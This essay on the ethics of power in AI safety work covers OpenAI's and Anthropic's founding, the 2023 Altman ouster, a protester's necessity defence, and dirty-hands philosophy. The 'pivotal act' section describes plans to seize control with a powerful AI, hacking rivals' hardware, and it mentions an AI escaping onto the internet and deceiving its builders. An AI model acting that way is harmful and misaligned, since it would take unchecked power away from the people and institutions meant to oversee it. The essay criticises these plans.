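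If they are right, the person who ends up running a safety-minded company may be less honest than most people who care about safety, because the contest for the top job favours forceful people. An organisation could look for leaders who don't much want to lead, but such leaders might be worse at beating its rivals.

Several studies have found no corrupting effect. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* reports two preregistered replications of well-known 2012 field studies in which people of high social status had seemed to behave worse. The replications found no such link. The experiments in *When those who know do share* gave no good evidence that power makes people withhold information, apart from a hint in one small study. Power may well make some people more selfish when they stand to gain from it, but psychologists have not proved Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt.

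The evidence for self-serving judgement is firmer. In 1995 Linda Babcock and colleagues asked pairs of people to settle a lawsuit over a road accident. Some learned which side they were on before they read the case, and others only afterwards. About 28% of the pairs who knew their sides first failed to agree, compared with 6% of the others, because each side had come to see the facts in its own favour. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, with largely similar results. A founder who studies who should control AI is like someone who knew their side before reading the case. She can't forget which side she is on, but she can ask people with nothing to gain from her company to read the same evidence.

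### Leaders and their followers

Even if power does not change a leader, he may have to do what his followers want. Weber observed that anyone who wants to establish justice by force needs a following, which he called a "machine", and has to keep rewarding it. The revolutionaries of his day offered their followers revenge, a feeling of righteousness, adventure, booty and power. What the leader achieves then depends on his followers' motives, not his own. Weber doubted that most followers ever truly believe in the cause, and expected them to become ordinary spoils-seekers soon after they won.

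The founder of an AI company, like the leader of a revolutionary army, depends on people she has to keep rewarding, though her engineers are not out for revenge. If she announces a long pause, some of them may leave for a rival that is still building, and her investors, who want a return, may refuse to pay for the next model. She might care about safety as much as ever and still be unable to act on it.

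Followers can also keep a leader committed to safety. If most of the engineers joined because they were worried about AI, a founder who neglected it might lose them. That is a good reason to hire such people, though outsiders may think the group is just giving jobs to its friends.

### Richard Ngo on power and resistance

Richard Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, argued that outsiders do see the AI safety community as seeking power. He called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, preferring people who worry about AI when hiring and making grants, and trying to control which values AI systems have. He acknowledged that nobody gets anything done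 without some of this, but he thought the community did more of it than most advocacy groups because it cares so much about results, feels that time is short and concentrates on elites.

He also claimed that people who gather power meet resistance, even when they have good arguments. Since people often invent good arguments to justify wanting power, it is sensible to judge a proposal partly by who would gain power from it. Ngo attributed several kinds of backlash to this resistance, including attacks on billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, and a movement to speed up AI by making it open to everyone. He expected the struggle to get harder as more people realise that control of AI is worth having, because advocates will then face opponents who are extremely good at winning power.

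Ngo recommended relying more on legitimacy, for instance by informing the public or designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI. He also thought officials' competence mattered more than whether they were already worried about AI, since capable people would come to see the danger as the evidence grew. In a later addition, he warned against believing that it is your job to *ensure* that things go well. Someone who believes this will try to control other people in case they spoil the plan. When those people resist, she will worry more and try to control them more tightly.

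Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time, and he added a note saying so after readers complained. They pointed out that his employer was seeking far more power than any campaign group, and that it might benefit if advocates had less influence. Some of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to stop companies like OpenAI. His conflict of interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it does draw attention to a weakness. Ngo had already argued that people expect companies to seek power and distrust them for it. That distrust had not stopped OpenAI from growing, so the world's defences against power may work much better on nonprofits than on companies with popular products.

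The backlash may also arise simply because rules that slow AI down cost companies money. Companies would resist those rules whoever proposed them, just as polluters resist environmental laws. And a campaigner who asks the government to regulate AI gains hardly any power herself if it agrees. Ngo replied to readers that many proposals would let people from the AI safety community decide which models to allow. Whether they would have that power depends on how the law is written, and an agency that answers to elected politicians is easier to defend than a panel of experts who all know one another.

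A reader who later reviewed Ngo's essay thought AI safety would divide American voters along party lines as soon as it became a major issue, however modestly advocates behaved. This may be too gloomy, but it counts against the idea that modesty would have prevented most of the hostility.

His advice about competence has aged fairly well. Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September 2026, and by then state officials who had never belonged to the AI safety community were suing OpenAI. But it works only if the evidence of danger arrives while people can still act on it. If a dangerous system gives little warning, competence won't help an official who isn't already worried.

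### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". That December they and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. In the email, Altman claimed that someone will control advanced AI and that the right people would use it better, but he did not ask whether those people would remain the right ones.

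By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided they needed far more money, and they fell out over who would control a for-profit version of the organization. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that the purpose of OpenAI was to avoid an AI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator. In the same email they asked Sam Altman why it mattered so much to him to be chief executive. Musk left the board in 2018 and founded his own AI company in 2023.

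Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders. If their distrust was justified, the argument for seeking power had already failed once, within about five years, among people who had sincerely believed it. Anthropic's founders then acted on the same argument. They could reply, perhaps correctly, that they had learned from the failure and chosen better people and a better structure, but OpenAI's founders had also thought carefully about its structure.

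OpenAI and Anthropic probably made the race faster. Google had developed chatbots but was slow to release them, and it hurried after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic, which had held back its own chatbot that summer, released Claude in March 2023. TechCrunch reported soon afterwards that Anthropic was telling investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Telling investors this helps raise money, but it also gives every rival a reason to hurry.

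In Anthropic's defense, it published a policy on dangerous capabilities before its main competitors did, and they later adopted similar ones. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms also suggests that its leaders still care about safety. But if they dropped the promise to pause because acting alone would have put them at too great a disadvantage, the careful founder has joined the race without gaining enough control to achieve her purpose in joining.

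In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing and help if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise is a useful test of motives, because someone who wants AI to be safe, whoever builds it, should be glad to keep it. No leading company has yet stood aside for another. Each may honestly doubt that its rivals are careful enough, but if Yudkowsky's argument is right, each would doubt this even of a careful rival.

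### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders provided a safeguard against bad leadership. A nonprofit board, most of whom held no shares in the company, could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors voted to remove Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to AI safety and effective altruism.

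The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. One of them was Sutskever, who had voted to remove him. Altman was back within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

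This looks a lot like what Weber described, with the directors as leaders who had no following. The employees had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But many also admired Altman, and the board had given them no detailed reason for dismissing him. Nobody can say how many would have signed without the share sale, or if they had heard a good explanation.

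The case also supports Ngo's emphasis on legitimacy. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If the directors had said this at once, they might have won over some of the staff. She also said they had acted in secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. They may have been right, but the secrecy left hardly anyone ready to defend their decision.

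WilmerHale, a law firm the new board hired, reported in March 2024 that the old board had removed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of worry about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The affair was therefore not simply an attempt to seize OpenAI for the sake of safety. However, Reuters and others reported that during those five days the board asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and possibly merge OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he declined. The staff would probably have left if he had accepted, but if they had stayed, people who worried about AI would have lawfully gained control of two of the leading companies within a week.

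### One group stopping everyone else

Some advocates have hoped for much more control than this. They want a careful group to build a powerful and obedient AI before anyone else does, and then use it to shut down every other project, which they call a "pivotal act". In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) writes that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported the idea, though he did not think any leading company did. He reconstructs their reasoning as follows. Artificial general intelligence could kill everyone, and if the first group to build a safe version lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one. So the first group should destroy the others' hardware, perhaps by hacking it or using tiny robots.

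Critch accepted that AI could kill everyone and that somebody must eventually stop unsafe projects, but he denied that the group with the AI had to do it. Long before its systems were that powerful, the group could demonstrate them to neutral and influential outsiders and persuade those outsiders to help regulate AI. He agreed that humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but he objected to AI companies planning to do this themselves.

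He also thought the plan would do harm before anyone carried it out. A company that intended to attack its rivals would have to hire people willing to take on the whole world. Other institutions would stop trusting it, and its staff would suspect one another of disloyalty. Word would get out as people left, and rivals who feared for their property and perhaps their lives would take more risks to win. If the group got its powerful AI, it would feel pressure to act before anyone could stop it, and it would be relying on a system that might be deceiving it.

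These objections seem strong, and the unilateralist's curse adds to them, because the group most confident that its AI was safe would be the most likely to act. Governments would also treat a private attack on data centres as terrorism or war. To succeed, the group would need enough power to defeat those governments, and with that power it could do almost anything else it liked. Its members might intend to stop once the danger had passed, but everyone else would have only their promise to rely on.

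Supporters of a pivotal act reply that they are more pessimistic than Critch, not more reckless. One commenter wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan for someone who cannot get the United Nations to care. This is the best argument for acting alone, and it was hard to answer in 2022. It is somewhat weaker now that people with authority are discussing limits on AI, although none of them has stopped the AI race.

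Another commenter doubted that the first group would need to attack anyone. A safe and powerful AI might instead help people develop vaccines, deter attackers and negotiate agreements. That would be much better than attacking if defence can keep up with attack, but it would fail if a single unsafe system could do irreparable damage before anyone responded.

In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many people and institutions should change humanity's course through many separate acts. He admitted that this takes more coordination, but he thought it might be more feasible and would involve less extreme risks. For example, a company that wants to prepare for an emergency could help a government or an international body develop a way to shut down a dangerous system, and let that government or body decide whether to use it. Some advocates distrust governments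 more than they distrust the company and would think this dangerous, but they would then have to explain why other people should trust the company.

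## Without public office, who authorises them and who holds them to account?

Walzer offers three reasons why many people think politicians are morally worse than everyone else. Politicians claim to act on other people's behalf while also serving themselves, they rule over the people they serve, and they use or threaten violence against their own citizens as well as foreigners. Few AI safety advocates hold public office, but some of these reasons also apply to them.

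### A campaigner, a company head and a regulator

Walzer's politician claims to cheat people on their own behalf, which a shopkeeper who cheats her customers does not, and his rivals' willingness to lie for power makes it hard for him to stop. A campaigner for a halt to AI similarly says she is acting for everyone alive, including people who would like to have the technology, and she may get a salary and some attention for it. Unlike the politician, she doesn't govern anyone or use force, although the halt she wants would need the state's force.

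The head of a frontier AI company looks more like the shopkeeper, but he describes his company's purpose as a politician would. OpenAI's stated mission, for example, is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Walzer's second reason fits him even better. One of Walzer's complaints about rulers is that they take chances for our greater good that put some of us in danger, in an adventure that is not always ours. A company head who builds something he believes could kill everyone is taking such chances with the lives of people who never voted for him. Unlike a ruler, he has no police of his own, though he can call them.

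All three reasons apply to a regulator who licenses AI models. She acts for the public but also has a career to think about, she can forbid things, and the courts will enforce her decisions. She is also the only one of the three people who can easily say who authorised her. A legislature defined her powers, judges can overturn her decisions, and a minister can usually replace her.

Walzer thought most people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. He compared it to the legal right not to incriminate oneself. Politicians give up this right when they run for office, and voters decide whether to elect them. A founder also gives it up, but without seeking anyone's approval.

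### What a role can permit

Some philosophers think an office can create duties that override ordinary morality. The usual example is a defence barrister who tries to make an honest witness sound unsure, even though her client has privately admitted to the burglary. If the client's brother did this, he would be helping a burglar escape. The barrister can answer that trials protect innocent people only if every defendant has someone committed to their side, so her role requires what would be wrong for the brother. A president or a general might defend a lie or a killing in the same way.

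But the barrister's answer begins with the protection of innocent people, a reason anybody could accept, and this supports Coady's objection that roles have no moral authority of their own. The American philosopher Arthur Applbaum made this point in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) with the example of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Sanson executed criminals for Louis XVI, then Louis XVI himself, and then people the revolutionaries considered enemies. Each time he could say that he was doing his job. Applbaum replied that an act is still a killing even if a profession has another name for it. Sanson's defence depended on the legitimacy of the courts that sent him his victims, and his job could not make those courts legitimate.

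A role therefore helps most when it belongs to a worthwhile institution that limits what the holder may do and can remove anyone who exceeds those limits. An unelected advocate will struggle to find such a role. A campaign group's staff have duties to its donors, but the donors can't permit them to deceive a senator, because that permission isn't theirs to give. A chief executive owes his shareholders a good deal, but they can't authorise him to endanger other people.

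Engineers have a better claim to authorisation, because American professional codes require them to put public safety first and to notify an appropriate authority if someone overrules them when lives are in danger. An AI researcher who reports a concealed test result could reasonably cite that principle, even if she has never joined a profession that enforces it. It would justify giving a warning, and perhaps breaking a confidence, but not sabotage.

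Other advocates say that they represent people who cannot speak for themselves, such as future generations. In his work on such claims, the political theorist Michael Saward cites the singer Bono, who said that he represented many Africans who had no voice, admitted that they had not asked him to, and hoped they were glad. Saward thinks an unelected person can sometimes represent others if those people can accept or reject the claim. Africans could at least tell Bono to stop, but future generations can't object, so someone who speaks for them has even less reason to assume that they would approve of her methods.

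People without any office have also claimed an exemption because of the size of their plans. Coady's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens with Lady Carbury, a character in Anthony Trollope's novel *The Way We Live Now*, defending the swindler Melmotte. He may ruin hundreds, she says, but he may also create a world in which millions are rich and happy, and "one cannot measure such men by the ordinary rule." Nobody appointed Melmotte to anything, so she can't appeal to his role and relies entirely on her own forecast as an admirer.

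### Democratic dirty hands

Walzer's politician struggles with his conscience more or less alone. Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, thought this account left out the citizens. In *Political Ethics and Public Office* (1987), he described "democratic dirty hands", in which an official does wrong with the public's authority and the public shares the guilt.

Suppose a government wants a treaty limiting AI, but the other side will sign only if it gets back a dissident who fled abroad, and everyone knows he will go to prison for life. The government puts the deal to the voters, wins the election and hands him over. People who voted for the deal can hardly say that only the foreign minister has dirty hands. But she is no less guilty because ten million people agreed with her. Those who voted against the deal have a much better claim to innocence, though they will benefit from the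 treaty too and may owe something to the dissident's family.

If the minister hands the dissident over at night and tells nobody, the voters have not authorised it. She has wronged them as well as him, because the decision was partly theirs. Thompson saw this as a serious difficulty, since a good deal of official wrongdoing works only if it stays secret. As partial remedies, citizens can debate a general policy without knowing the details of each case, a few legislators can examine the details in private, and the official can disclose everything later and face the voters then.

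AI companies have only a weak claim to this sort of authority. A customer who pays for a chatbot accepts some risk for herself, but she can't accept it for her neighbours. Legislators could. New York's legislators considered banning the release of dangerous models and then publicly agreed to drop the ban, so someone might argue that they knowingly let the companies go ahead. That argument depends on what the legislators knew. Until some elected body has read METR's unredacted report on Anthropic, it is hard to say that the public has accepted the risks it describes. A committee of MPs could read it in confidence, which would be close to one of the remedies for secrecy.

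Campaigners can't easily claim the public's authority either. Polls suggest that most Americans want AI development to slow down. But pollsters did not ask them whether anyone should lie to a senator or chain a door shut to bring this about, and many would probably say no.

### Who decides the penalty

Walzer admired Weber's responsible politician, who knowingly does wrong and suffers for it ever after, but objected that this man "himself fixes the price he pays". The politician rightly tells us that nobody else can know how much he suffers, so nobody else can judge whether he has suffered enough. Walzer suspected such people of masochism or hypocrisy, though he admitted the suspicion is often wrong. He also worried that their guilt might have no end. He didn't want to live under rulers who believed they had already lost their souls, presumably because they would have little reason to avoid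 doing wrong again.

He preferred a definite penalty for a definite crime, after which the person's hands would be as clean as human hands can be. In a footnote he quotes Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop, who suggested that soldiers who had killed in war should abstain from communion for three years. The length is arbitrary, but the penance was finite and the soldier did not set it himself.

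The leaders of AI companies sometimes sound like Weber's politician. There is no particular reason to doubt Amodei's regret about seeking money from the Gulf, but the company gave up nothing as a result. In January 2026 he wrote that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge is large, but they chose the percentage and can choose the recipients, and they presented it as a response to inequality, not as a penalty for anything they had done.

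Walzer found a better model in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins* (1949), about Russian revolutionaries who plot to kill a grand duke in 1905. Kaliayev, who is to throw the bomb, holds back the first time because two children are in the carriage. He kills the duke two days later, refuses to save himself by betraying his comrades, and goes to the gallows believing that his death will atone for the murder. Walzer thought the play exaggerated the sensible doctrine that a person who breaks a serious rule for good reasons should accept a penalty for it, as people do in civil disobedience.

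But Kaliayev's death does nothing for the duke's widow, and a man who is glad to die has again partly chosen his own penalty. Willingness to hang is also a poor guide to whether a killing was right, since plenty of fanatics have been willing. Waiting for the police afterwards could not make the murder of an AI executive acceptable. The useful part of the model is that someone else decides the penalty, and this works for much smaller offences.

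Walzer observed that the state punishes people who break the law for moral reasons, as in civil disobedience, but that usually nobody punishes politicians who break moral rules for reasons of state. Most campaigners are like the first group. Heads of AI companies are closer to the politicians, because building a dangerous AI model is mostly legal. OpenAI's board did remove its chief executive, but he was reinstated within days.

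### Punishing someone who did the right thing

Stephen de Wijze argued in *Punishing 'Dirty Hands'* (2013) that punishment is appropriate in cases of dirty hands, although it seems unfair to punish a person for doing what she ought to have done. He accepted that the usual theories of punishment fit such cases badly, since they don't allow for an act that is right on the whole and still a wrong. For instance, someone who believes in deterrence would not want to deter the right decision.

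A moderate penalty could at least help to separate real emergencies from those claimed for convenience. If an official knows she will spend a year in prison for ordering torture, she may still order it to save a hundred people, but she is unlikely to do it to help her party. This assumes she is reasonably brave, since a timid official would let the hundred people die and a reckless one wouldn't be deterred.

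In 2004 a German court convicted Wolfgang Daschner, the Frankfurt police official who had ordered officers to threaten a kidnapper with torture, but gave him only a warning and a suspended fine of €10,800. He later got a senior post in the police administration. Germany had come close to what Walzer imagined, which was honouring a leader for the good he did and punishing him for the bad. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights decided that Germany had treated Daschner too leniently. It considered the fine almost token and too small to deter anyone, and it also criticised the appointment.

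Israel's Supreme Court took another approach in 1999, ruling that the government had no authority to approve physical force in interrogations in advance, but that an interrogator charged afterwards might plead necessity. The interrogator would then have to act at his own risk and explain himself to a court. I think this is the right arrangement for anyone who claims an emergency, because someone sure that lives depend on her should be willing to defend that in front of strangers. This arrangement fails if prosecutors never bring charges, and Israeli human rights groups have long complained that they hardly ever do.

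### The blockade of OpenAI

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. According to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, the police told them they could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and officers cut the chain. One of the protesters, Wynd Kaufmyn, had taught engineering at a local college for 40 years, as Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* reports.

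Kaufmyn planned to plead necessity, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Stop AI had announced the same defence for two members who blocked OpenAI's doors in 2024, on the grounds that the company "is building something that could kill everyone." In California, a defendant who pleads necessity has to show roughly the following:

1. She acted in an emergency, to prevent significant harm.
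2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. She did not create a greater danger than the one she prevented.
4. She believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed it too.
5. She had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

Kaufmyn could make a fair attempt at meeting the first condition. She told reporters there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, KQED reported, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell testified for her. Her lawyer also subpoenaed Sam Altman, but a court quashed the subpoena. The second and fourth conditions are much harder to meet. The police had offered her a legal alternative a few feet away. And 22 February was a Saturday, so even a reasonable person who shared all her fears would not have expected a chain on one company's door to delay AI by much.

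American courts have generally been unsympathetic to this defence when protesters break a law other than the law or policy they object to. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court refused it to people who had disrupted a tax office over American policy in El Salvador, partly because they could always have lobbied Congress. That ruling does not bind California's courts, but its reasoning would apply to Kaufmyn.

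In June 2026 the jury convicted her on all four counts. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that the jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered to stay 20 yards from OpenAI's offices. She was also fined, but could work off the fines through 128 hours of community service. Her lawyer said the judge had dismissed one count, interfering with a business, over free speech concerns.

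Kaufmyn had said before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences, and she did. But she also said she was "not the one that should be in jail", according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). She therefore fits Walzer's model of civil disobedience but does not see herself as having dirty hands, since she admits to breaking a law and not to doing wrong. Others may disagree, because OpenAI's staff had a small complaint if they could not get in, and a chained door is dangerous in a fire. If blocking the door was wrong, she still could not plead necessity in Walzer's sense, because the blockade was too unlikely to prevent anything.

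Kaufmyn's best defence is that she was trying to persuade people, not to stop OpenAI by force. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came to Stop AI's press conference before the trial, but outlets in several countries covered her going to jail. The lawful way of getting attention worked less well, and the penalty was part of what made the unlawful way work. The jury's verdict still counts against her, because twelve citizens heard the evidence and declined to approve what she had done. That is about as close as anyone has come to asking the public, though a juror could share her fear of AI and still vote to convict. Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans", but she also said that Stop AI was turning its attention to City Hall, because legislators are the ones who need to stop the companies.

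### Anthropic's admissions

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, the document Carlsmith had joined the company to work on. In it, Anthropic concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing advanced AI with more caution, less commercial pressure, and more attention to whether AI systems matter morally. It acknowledges that it is not creating Claude as an ideal developer would in an ideal world, and that this could leave Claude seriously worse off. It still takes full responsibility for its actions, and it apologises to any of its models it has already harmed or wronged.

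Companies rarely write about their main product as Anthropic does, but most of what it says stops short of admitting to a wrong. Nobody blames a wartime surgeon for falling short of the ideal when she has to operate in a tent by torchlight. Anthropic could defend itself in the same way, and it describes its strategy as a bet that taking part in AI development is better than staying out. The comparison fails because the surgeon did not help to start the war, whereas Anthropic is one of the competitors creating the pressure it regrets.

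The apology is also addressed to the models, and only in case they have been wronged. Nobody knows whether Claude can be wronged, but people certainly can be. If Carlsmith is right that no private company should be imposing this risk on people, they have a stronger complaint than the models do.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains a useful test of the company's own position. Anthropic tells Claude to judge whether someone is seeking power legitimately by considering whether the process is fair, whether the power is subject to real checks such as courts and elections, and whether the person is acting openly. Anthropic does well on fairness, having raised its money and hired its staff lawfully. It does less well on checks, because its founders will largely control it through their special shares, though courts and journalists can check it. It also does less well on openness, because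 it decides how much of METR's evidence the public may see.

An admission can sometimes be enough without a penalty. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission offered amnesty for political crimes under apartheid to people who told the whole truth about them. But a committee decided whether they had done so, victims could oppose the application, and most applicants were refused. Apartheid was also over. Anthropic decided for itself what to admit, and it is still doing what it has admitted to, although people who apologise for something are normally expected to stop doing it.

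Anthropic's frankness does give other people evidence to use. The nonprofits that sued in November quote the companies' leaders against them, so the admissions may yet lead to a penalty that someone else decides. But companies may respond by admitting less. Criminal courts manage a similar problem by giving shorter sentences to defendants who plead guilty, and a law on AI could reduce the fine for a company that discloses a danger before anyone else finds it. New York's legislators could not simply add this to the RAISE Act, though, because without the ban they dropped, there is little to fine a company for if it files its reports on time.

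## What kind of character do these roles demand?

Courts and voters never review most of what an AI safety advocate does. An adviser faces no penalty for a slanted sentence in a briefing, so a good deal depends on the adviser's character. Weber asked what sort of person should be allowed to put a hand on the wheel of history. He answered that such a person needs passion, a feeling of responsibility and a sense of proportion, and must struggle against vanity every day.

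### Passion, responsibility and proportion

Weber used "passion" to mean devotion to a cause. He distinguished it from "sterile excitation", Georg Simmel's phrase for the thrill that some intellectuals get from dramatic events. He saw a lot of this excitation in the German revolution around him. AI can give people the same thrill. Someone may spend an evening arguing about when the world will end and go home exhilarated, having done nothing to prevent it. A campaigner with passion in Weber's sense is more likely to spend the evening reading a ninety-page bill, because a definition on page 70 determines which AI models it covers.

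Passion is not enough unless it makes a person feel responsible to the cause. A campaigner who persuades a minister to set up a testing institute should go back a year later and find out whether it has tested anything. If it hasn't, she should tell her donors, although they would rather hear about the launch.

A sense of proportion is the ability to take in reality calmly, which requires some distance from events, other people and oneself. When a frightening test result about a new model appears online, a campaigner with a sense of proportion finds out how the testers got it before she tells her 50,000 followers, and she reads a reassuring result just as carefully. Weber thought it was hard for one person to combine warm passion with cool judgement, and possible only through long practice. It may be harder still for someone who thinks everyone she loves could die, since she may not really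 believe this if it never upsets her, but she will judge badly if she is always upset.

Weber most feared vanity, the need to be as visible as possible, and thought hardly anyone was free of it. He called it an occupational disease of academics, in whom it does little harm because it seldom spoils their research. It is more dangerous in politicians, who have to seek power and impress audiences. A vain politician may start to care more about the impression she makes than about the results, and settle for looking powerful. A campaigner for AI safety might have to choose between debating a famous chief executive on television and spending that hour with the official who is drafting the bill. The debate might do more good, but she should be suspicious if she always thinks so. She could also ask whether she would be pleased if a rival group got the law passed and took all the credit.

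The excuse for vanity in academics does not cover a safety researcher whose findings alarm ministers. If she publishes a frightening result unchecked in order to be first, her vanity may damage policy as well as the research.

Weber ended his lecture by comparing politics to the slow boring of hard boards. He thought people had a calling for it only if they could carry on when the world seemed too stupid or too base for what they offered. He feared that in ten years some of his excited listeners would be bitter, some would have settled dully into their jobs, and some would have escaped into mysticism. People who expect an AI catastrophe very soon are especially likely to burn out like this, since they may exhaust themselves by working as though, say, 2027 were the last year that mattered.

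### Why a reluctant politician may be safer

Someone with all these qualities, who is devoted, responsible and level-headed, could still lie whenever it seemed useful. Walzer also wants the candidate to have scruples about making the deal with the ward boss, and he wants this particular candidate to make it because he has them.

Bernard Williams gave a practical reason for this preference in "Politics and Moral Character" (1978). He argued that only people who are reluctant to do something morally disagreeable when it is really necessary have much chance of not doing it when it is unnecessary.

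To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that over a career, a politician's staff ask her 100 times to mislead the public, and that it is necessary 5 times. A politician with no scruples agrees to all 5, and also to 38 of the other 95, because she hardly looks into them. A reluctant politician makes her staff explain themselves, and agrees to 4 of the necessary deceptions and 5 of the others. By choosing the reluctant politician, the public loses one necessary deception and avoids 33 unnecessary ones. A politician who always refused would never deceive anyone needlessly, but she would fail the public all 5 times when deception was necessary. She would be better than the reluctant one only if those 4 extra failures were less bad than 5 needless deceptions.

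Reluctance helps only if it comes from seeing what is wrong with the act, because a timid person will also hesitate to tell a minister an unwelcome truth. An advocacy group that wants scrupulous people should listen when its staff object to something, even if they turn out to be mistaken. If it treats objectors as obstacles, they will leave, and the group will be left with people who were never troubled by such acts.

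### Machiavelli and the settled vices

Reluctance may also wear off. Tillyris (2015), in *‘Learning how not to be good’*, follows Walzer's candidate past election day, when he has to decide whether to keep his promise to the ward boss, and later whether to make another deal. Because the first deal already dirtied his hands, he gives up less by making a second, and he now has an office to lose if he refuses. After several deals, it would be melodramatic to expect him to agonise over each one.

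Walzer also expects a good politician to admit his guilt. Tillyris replies that opponents would use the admission to remove him, and that it makes little sense for a politician who dirtied his hands to win office to risk losing it by confessing. He discusses the British bombing of German cities. In wartime polls, at least 46% of the public opposed bombing civilians, and the government denied doing it. Arthur Harris, who led the bombers, defended the policy openly, and after the war the government did not honour him as it did other commanders. Walzer took this as a kind of public admission of guilt. Tillyris thinks the government was using Harris as a scapegoat, which seems at least as likely, since Churchill had approved the bombing and kept his reputation.

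Tillyris concludes that a good person who occasionally sins is the wrong model for politics. He accepts Machiavelli's advice that a ruler must learn how not to be good, and takes it to mean that politicians need certain vices, such as deceit and cruelty, as settled parts of their character. The lives of a saint and a ruler may both be admirable, but nobody can lead both at once. Shakespeare's Henry VI tries to. He is a kind king who never faces a terrible choice like the one about the hidden bombs, yet he loses his kingdom because he pities and trusts people who are plotting against him.

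Henry's story supports a weaker conclusion than this. He needed to know how treacherous people behave, but not to be treacherous himself. Machiavelli wanted rulers to resemble the fox partly because a fox recognises traps, and a person can learn to do that without setting any. A negotiator who has dealt with liars for twenty years may spot a false assurance from an AI company without ever giving one. Tillyris could answer that recognising a plot is no use to someone too kind to stop it. That may be true of a king with armed rivals. But an AI safety advocate has no army, and officials listen to her mainly because they believe what she tells them, so a habit of deceit would probably harm her more than it harms a prince.

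Tillyris (2019), in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, also rejects the idea that good politicians must suffer for what they do. In Sartre's play, Hoederer knows that his hands are dirty and is not tormented by it. Churchill wrote in his memoirs of the "inward excitement" that comes from "a prolonged balancing of terrible things". Philosophers since Plato have tended to see inner conflict as a kind of illness, so they expect it to hurt. Tillyris instead follows the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who thought that conflict is a normal part of life and can even be invigorating. An experienced politician still knows how her choices harm other people, but she is calm because she expected to face such choices when she went into politics.

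A person can be both calm and responsible, but Churchill's memoirs are not the best evidence of how he felt when he gave the orders, because he wrote them after winning the war. Tillyris also mentions the philosopher János Kis's worry that politicians may gradually stop noticing anything wrong with what they do. Tillyris replies that innocent people can be more dangerous, like Sartre's Hugo, who would sooner shed blood than let his party compromise. He is right about Hugo, but this doesn't show that experienced people are safe. A politician who feels no resistance to lying needs some other way to notice when a lie is unnecessary, and Tillyris does not say what it would be.

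### Hall on the appeal of dirty hands

Edward Hall, a political theorist at the University of Sheffield, thinks the idea of dirty hands may itself make people less responsible. In *Seductions of Power* (Hall, 2026), he borrows Williams's question of who is supposed to learn from this philosophy, and for what purpose.

Powerful politicians might be people who must sometimes do wrong for the public good. But in any real case, a responsible politician has strong reasons to resist advice that she must. She knows that leaders have often falsely claimed that wrongdoing was necessary, and that officials who want permission for something terrible will tell her that this time it really is. She has also heard Weber's warnings about vanity, and realises that she might enjoy the glory of a hard decision.

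Hall calls the theory "seductive" because it describes the leader as a kind of martyr who ruins herself for everyone else. He cites the writer Ariel Dorfman's observation that torturers generally think of themselves as patriots who get their hands dirty, and perhaps lose some sleep, to protect the rest of us. Unless most torture was necessary, most of these people were wrong. Several senior British politicians, including Theresa May and Boris Johnson, have referred to the story of the hidden bomb before a parliamentary committee when discussing torture and other cruel treatment.

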